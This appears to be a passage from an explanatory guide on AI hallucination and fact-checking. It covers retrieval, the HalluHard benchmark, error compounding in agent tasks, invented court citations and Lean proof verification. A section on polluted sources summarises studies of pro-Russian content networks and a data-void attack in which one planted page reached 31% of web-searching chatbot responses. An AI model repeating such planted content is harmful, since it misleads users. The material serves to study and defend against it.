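This mechanism can fail if the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper by other people. Something similar may have happened when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles. Nobody examined those models' activations, however.

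Later work suggests that training can change what a model treats as familiar. After Sutradhar and Roger finetuned a model on a single falsehood, it became more likely to judge unrelated invented names to be real. They did not test whether the same mechanism was responsible, or whether the model became more willing to answer questions about those names.

A familiarity signal would not protect a model from the Port Tamsel documents. After the model had read hundreds of them, the port's name would be familiar, so the model would probably answer. The signal reflects whether the model has encountered a subject, and it would be equally strong if everything the model had read about that subject were false.

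### Incentives or architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that language models would still produce falsehoods even if tests stopped rewarding guesses. They describe the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a "coherence engine" that continues text plausibly and has no access to the world. Where training data is sparse, it produces coherent fiction. Its token probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether the model has learned the answer. Rewarding it for abstaining would therefore teach it another pattern of words without giving it a basis for deciding when to use that pattern.

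Part of this disagreement arises because they describe OpenAI's position as the view that hallucination is only a product of incentives. But Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors for statistical reasons, even on perfect data, and they use incentives to explain why false answers survive later training. Both groups therefore expect a model to generate falsehoods after pretraining.

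The dispute is over whether later training can teach a model to decline the right questions. A transformer has to produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know", so Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that it has no way to withhold an answer is too strong. Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned an internal default that leads to such a reply. The Gemini 4 models with a 4% hallucination rate gave a wrong answer to only one in 25 of the questions they did not answer correctly.

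A low rate doesn't prove that a model declines the right questions, because it could also come from declining too many. A direct test would require the model to answer the questions it had declined. If it were right on 85% of the questions it chose to answer and 20% of those it had declined, its abstentions would be well chosen. If both figures were 85%, its abstentions would be no better than random.

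Other evidence suggests models have some basis for choosing whether to answer or abstain. GPT-4's confidence after pretraining matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and probes on several models' activations separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance. A lack of precedent in the training text is also useful information, since a model is likely to be wrong about a birthday it has never seen. The model can use that information without a human-like sense of its own ignorance.

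Incentives can change how a model uses this information, but they can't supply it when it is missing. If the AUC is 0.5, confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and raising the threshold only reduces the number of answers. Coherent falsehoods may be worse, because the model can be highly confident in them. The Port Tamsel model might be 99% confident in the false claim that the strike began on 3 March. At t = 0.9, its expected score for answering would be 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90, but its actual score would be −9.

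Repeated training with that penalty might correct the date, but only because the answer key contained information missing from the documents. A key based on the same documents would reward 3 March. Ackermann and Emanuilov are therefore right that a reward is not an independent source of truth. Their argument is much weaker for rare facts, where the model can learn from correct keys that poorly supported guesses are usually wrong.

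One proposal is a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured database and makes the model abstain when a claim fails. Its developers report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. Kalai and colleagues think even a better check of this kind would leave an incentive problem, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining rewards guessing whenever a search finds nothing.

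However, their own example of a system that never hallucinates is similar to the oracle. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Both systems avoid inventing answers by looking them up, so if the database gives 3 March as the start of the Port Tamsel strike, both will give that date.

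## Checking answers against sources, tools and proofs

Checking an answer against a database or any other source means testing both how the model used the source and whether the source is right. It takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact. Rewrite them so that each makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the bridge.
2. Find a source for each claim. Start with the one the model cited, and search for one if it cited nothing.
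3. Read the source and decide whether it supports the claim.
4. Decide whether the source deserves trust, based on its record and on where its information came from.

Only the fourth step could show that the Port Tamsel answers are false. They would pass the first three because the harbour board's minutes give 3 March as the date the strike began.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose part of its meaning. "The line closed because the bridge was unsafe" means that the line closed, that the bridge was unsafe, and that the unsafe bridge caused the closure. A checker who tests only the first two claims could approve a false explanation.

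### A worked example with twenty claims

Suppose a publisher of railway guides asks a chatbot for a short history of a branch line and splits the answer into 20 claims. The chatbot cites a source for 17 of them, and the cited pages support 14. Of those 14, 12 rest on independent, reliable sources, and the other two rest on pages that repeat a misprint from a guidebook.

| Calculation | What it measures |
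|---|---|
| 17/20 = 85% | How often the chatbot gives a source to check |
| 14/17 = 82% | How often a citation supports the claim attached to it |
| 14/20 = 70% | How much of the answer its own sources support |
| 12/14 = 86% | How often a supported claim rests on a good source |
| 12/20 = 60% | How much of the answer has both support and a good source |

These figures don't measure the answer's accuracy, because a claim without a citation may be true and a reliable source is sometimes wrong. If railway records confirmed 11 of the 12 well-sourced claims and 5 of the other 8, the accuracy would be 16/20, or 80%.

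The figures also don't account for what an answer omits. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical summaries, cites an audit of answers about baby care and pregnancy, the vast majority of which left out basic medical safeguards. Every claim in such an answer could be well supported, so a checker needs a separate list of what a safe answer must include.

### Claim checking at scale

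Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, applied the first three steps to the summaries that Google generates above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending US searches and collected 7,583 summaries. They used a model to split the summaries into claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. It sorted 98,020 claims into five groups:

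| Label | Share | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page states the claim directly. | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for *Sinners*. |
| Vague | 4.4% | The pages support it only loosely. | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The cited pages disagree. | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024. |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts it. | Artemis II orbits the Moon. (The pages describe a flyby.) |
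| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page mentions it. | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for Coachella. |

The last three groups make up 11.0% of the claims before rounding. This figure measures missing support, some of which may come from the method. The researchers did not collect text from social media pages. If those pages supported every contradicted or omitted claim in the summaries that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the search and the check, so correct temperatures could look wrong.

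Other errors may be missing from the count, because facts the model failed to extract would not have been checked against a source. In a sample of 100 summaries, people found 273 such facts, about one in six.

Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims. An answer can cite a credible site for a claim that doesn't appear there, or accurately summarize an unreliable site, so the third step can't replace the fourth.

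### Retrieval, and conflicts with memory

Many chatbots now look for sources before they answer, a method called retrieval. A typical system for a fixed collection of documents works as follows:

1. Software splits the documents into passages and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for it too and picks the passages with the most similar ones.
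3. The software adds those passages to the model's prompt.
4. The model writes an answer from the prompt and what it learned in training, usually with citations.

A web-searching chatbot replaces the first two steps with a search engine, and the model may write several queries of its own.

A common measure of similarity divides the dot product of the two embeddings, q·d, by the product of their lengths. If a question has the embedding (3, 4), a passage with (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96 and a passage with (4, −3) scores 0. The score measures closeness in meaning, so a sentence that dates the bridge's opening to 1913 scores about as high as one that dates it to 1931. A question about the Port Tamsel strike would retrieve the false documents because they match it closely.

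When a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model often follows the passage. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, misleading context made one model lose about two-thirds of its reliably correct answers. Following the passage helps when the passage is right, as when a simulated search led models to give up false facts that had been planted in them. Sometimes a model instead sticks with what it learned, as Llama 4 Scout did with the date of the Battle of White Mountain.

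An ideal reader would weigh the document against what they already knew. Suppose a model gives 1931 a probability of 0.95 and 1913 a probability of 0.05, then retrieves a page that gives the year as 1913. Pages like this would give 1913 in 90% of cases if that year were right, and in 2% of cases if 1931 were. The page therefore multiplies the odds of 1913 by 45, which raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.70. If the model had started with 0.995 on 1931, the probability of 1913 would reach only 0.18. If the page just retells the guidebook, it would give 1913 whichever year was right, so the probability should stay at 0.05.

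Models can't be relied on to make this adjustment. In the news-outlet test described earlier, how far models moved towards an outlet's claims was almost unrelated to the outlet's reliability. A user who sees an answer change after a search should open the page that changed it.

### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that must cite sources do so correctly. The benchmark has 950 starting questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation contains three answers.

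For the first three subjects, an automated judge checks individual claims:

1. It extracts claims together with their citations.
2. It searches for evidence in up to five rounds and stops early if it has enough.
3. It fetches the full text of web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited work exists as described, and whether that work supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either test fails.

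Reading the full text matters because a model can cite a suitable paper and invent its contents. In one example, a model cited the paper on the question set SimpleQA for the claim that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it describes questions chosen to have answers that should not change over time.

Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge flags a whole answer if it contains an invented package, import or function. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 starting questions for each of the other subjects and checked up to five claims per answer.

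These are the hallucination rates of the two models they tested both with and without web search:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2 thinking, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
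| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search helped most with research and medicine. It did not reduce GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases or Claude's on programming.

Search was better at preventing invented references than at making claims match their sources. On research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search, but 29.5% of its claims were still unsupported by the cited source. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of claims were still unsupported. This was partly because the models couldn't open the PDFs they found. Confirming that a cited paper exists is therefore a weak check on a model's claims about it.

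The rates are much higher than a user should expect on ordinary questions, because many of these questions concern obscure material and a true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination. On about 120 claims, the judge's decisions matched those of two human annotators 97.0% of the time for references but only 87.9% of the time for content. Both models were among the strongest available at the start of 2026, and the field has advanced since.

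A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests checking answers about obscure but real subjects first. Models tended to decline questions about invented papers and artworks but to guess about real ones that few people had written about. A model's training data may have included just enough about an obscure subject for it to attempt an answer.

### How an early error carries through a long task

In the three subjects with citations, the hallucination rate rose in later answers. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models treating their own earlier mistakes as part of the context. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. The hallucination rate fell during programming conversations, perhaps because the follow-up questions became narrower.

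Suppose the railway publisher gives an agent a task with thirty steps. In the first, the agent takes the bridge's opening year, 1913, from a page based on the guidebook. It later uses that date to work out the bridge's age, write a paragraph about troop trains and propose an anniversary event. The four statements in the finished report all depend on one lookup, so their agreement doesn't confirm the date, though a reader could think it does. Each later step may still be sound given that date.

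Even reliable steps can add up to an unreliable task. If each of thirty steps is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, the probability that all thirty are right is

0.98³⁰ = 0.55.

Without assuming independence, the probability that every step is right could be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.98. It would be 0.98 if a single misunderstanding made every step wrong in 2% of tasks and all other tasks had no errors. It would be 0.40 if no task ever had more than one wrong step. The 0.55 estimate also holds without independence if 98% is the chance that each step is right given that all the earlier ones were.

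The calculation gives the chance that every step is right. This isn't quite the chance that the result is usable, because a wrong step may not affect the result, and an agent may notice and correct the error.

If a check after each step finds and corrects 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the probability that all thirty steps are correct rises to 0.89. If checking every step is impractical, the publisher should check the claims that most later steps depend on before the agent uses them. Looking up the opening year after the first step takes one search, while correcting it at the end means finding and rewriting everything the agent derived from it.

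### Sources that someone has polluted

Retrieval can also bring in falsehoods published on purpose. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* reports that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 that spread 207 false claims. That is about 17,000 articles per claim on average, so a checker who counted pages would find wide agreement even though all the articles came from one network.

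A falsehood can get into chatbot responses without much repetition if reliable sites have written little about its subject. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, found that a single planted page on such a subject appeared in 31% of chatbot responses, and only 26.8% of the planted content that the chatbots cited or used came with a warning.

The latest audit is more encouraging about prominent news stories. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

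*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 responses (7%). Search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), meaning that the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

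Most of the chatbots' other responses mixed accurate and misleading statements. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites had spread it. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. Looking for the original article would have exposed the error.

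Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes an earlier NewsGuard audit that found false information in 35% of chatbot responses on news topics, up from 18% a year before. Chatbots often declined such questions in 2024 but answered all of them in 2025. The 2026 results look much better, but the audits used different questions and definitions of failure, so the difference doesn't measure improvement.

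The new audit may also make the chatbots look more accurate than they are, because NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories. Abu-Fadel reports separate research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. The two groups of stories may have differed in other ways too, but the gap is a reason for users to be more careful with claims that are too new, too local or too uninteresting for a fact-checker to have examined.

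Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher whom NPR interviewed, suggests asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again and summarise them. He finds the second answer is usually better. Unlike asking "Are you sure?", this request can bring in new information. Chatbots can also find corrections in other languages. In one of Caulfield's examples, the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish.

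### Invented citations in court

Court decisions publicly record what happens when people don't check AI output. The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of legal decisions involving AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations of cases that don't exist. He says it generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so an opponent's allegation is not enough. The database doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

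Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the list held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had roughly tripled to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the company Vaquill, which analysed a copy.

These numbers can't show how often legal AI tools make mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem or how many invented citations courts missed. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

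Specialised tools reduce hallucination but do not eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems that use retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. It also mentions a change to court rules that requires filings to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". HalluHard applies the same two tests to references and content. With a case database, a lawyer can confirm in seconds that a case exists, but must read the judgment to confirm that it is cited accurately. The lawyer must also check that no later court has overruled it.

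### Running code and taking measurements

A checker can test some claims directly, without consulting documents. If a model writes a program that calls a nonexistent function, running that line produces an error. In one example from *HalluHard*, the code passes an invented option, "ignore_comments", to Python's standard function for reading JSON data. Python rejects the option immediately, though a reviewer could easily overlook it because the name sounds plausible.

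A program can run without errors and still give wrong answers, so it also needs tests with known results. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function passes a test on any year from 1901 to 2099, yet it is wrong about 1900 and 2100. Tests written by the same model may leave out those years, so someone else should choose the test cases or take them from the specification.

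Physical claims can be checked by measurement. A kitchen thermometer can show that water doesn't boil at 80°C at sea level, however many documents support that claim. The instrument's precision limits which claims it can settle. A tape accurate to 10 centimetres can show that a 112-metre platform isn't 120 metres long, but it can't distinguish 112.02 metres from 112.05. Some facts, such as the year a bridge opened, can't be measured at all. The checker has to use records made at the time, which need the same scrutiny as other sources.

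### Proof checkers

Mathematics allows the strictest check. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms and results it has already verified. In Lean, a widely used checker, a small core program makes the final check. It applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds, so a model can generate thousands of failed attempts without anyone needing to read them.

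In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence used a system running a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Scott Aaronson, who posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, wrote that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

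The people reading the proof checked whether the formal statement matched what mathematicians meant. Lean could not do this, because a proof checker verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it receives.

The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are each +1 or −1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of an input measures how much changing it tends to change the polynomial's value. The conjecture says that if the value varies enough, at least one input must have substantial influence. The crucial detail is that the lower limit on this influence depends only on the variance and the polynomial's degree, d, and not on the number of inputs, n.

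Suppose someone formalised the statement carelessly and let the limit depend on n as well. The result would then be easy to prove. The influences of all the inputs always add up to at least the variance, so at least one input has an influence of at least

variance / n.

With a variance of 0.1 and a million inputs, this guarantees only 0.0000001, and the guarantee shrinks towards zero as n grows. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but it would prove a standard fact, not the conjecture.

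Other mismatches are harder to see. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem about differences may not mean what a reader expects. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof. A reviewer should therefore read the final statement and every definition it uses, look for an example that satisfies the assumptions, and check which axioms the proof relies on. This is far less work than checking the whole proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

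A proof also can't establish the facts about the world that it assumes. For example, there was no strike at Port Tamsel, but given the premises that one began on 3 March and lasted twelve days, Lean could verify that it ended on 15 March.

### Choosing a check

Checking answers thoroughly takes a lot of time. For *HalluHard*, two postgraduates needed around ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims from ten answers. The automated judge's searches cost about 11 cents for ten answers, not counting the expense of running the model, but its decisions about content were less reliable.

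A rough rule is that a check is worth doing if

p × c × L > K,

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, c is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and K is the cost of the check. A trial on questions with known answers, like the publisher's earlier one, can supply estimates of p and c. The rule ignores false alarms, which add to the cost if a check often rejects true claims.

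Suppose the publisher can look up a claim online for £2 and catch 60% of errors, or pay £40 for an archive search or a measurement that catches 95%. The last two columns give the average saving after the cost of the check:

| Claim | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Online lookup | Archive or measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year in a photo caption | 10% | £50 | £1 | −£35 |
| Height limit for lorries under the bridge | 2% | £100,000 | £1,198 | £1,860 |

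The caption is worth only a quick lookup. The height limit is less likely to be wrong, but the publisher should have someone measure the clearance, because a lorry could hit the bridge if the limit is wrong.

The value of c depends heavily on where the check gets its information. If every page the online lookup finds repeats the guidebook, c is close to zero for errors that came from the guidebook, and even a £2 lookup is a waste of money. The publisher would do better to spend the money on one railway record from 1931 than on another twenty web pages.
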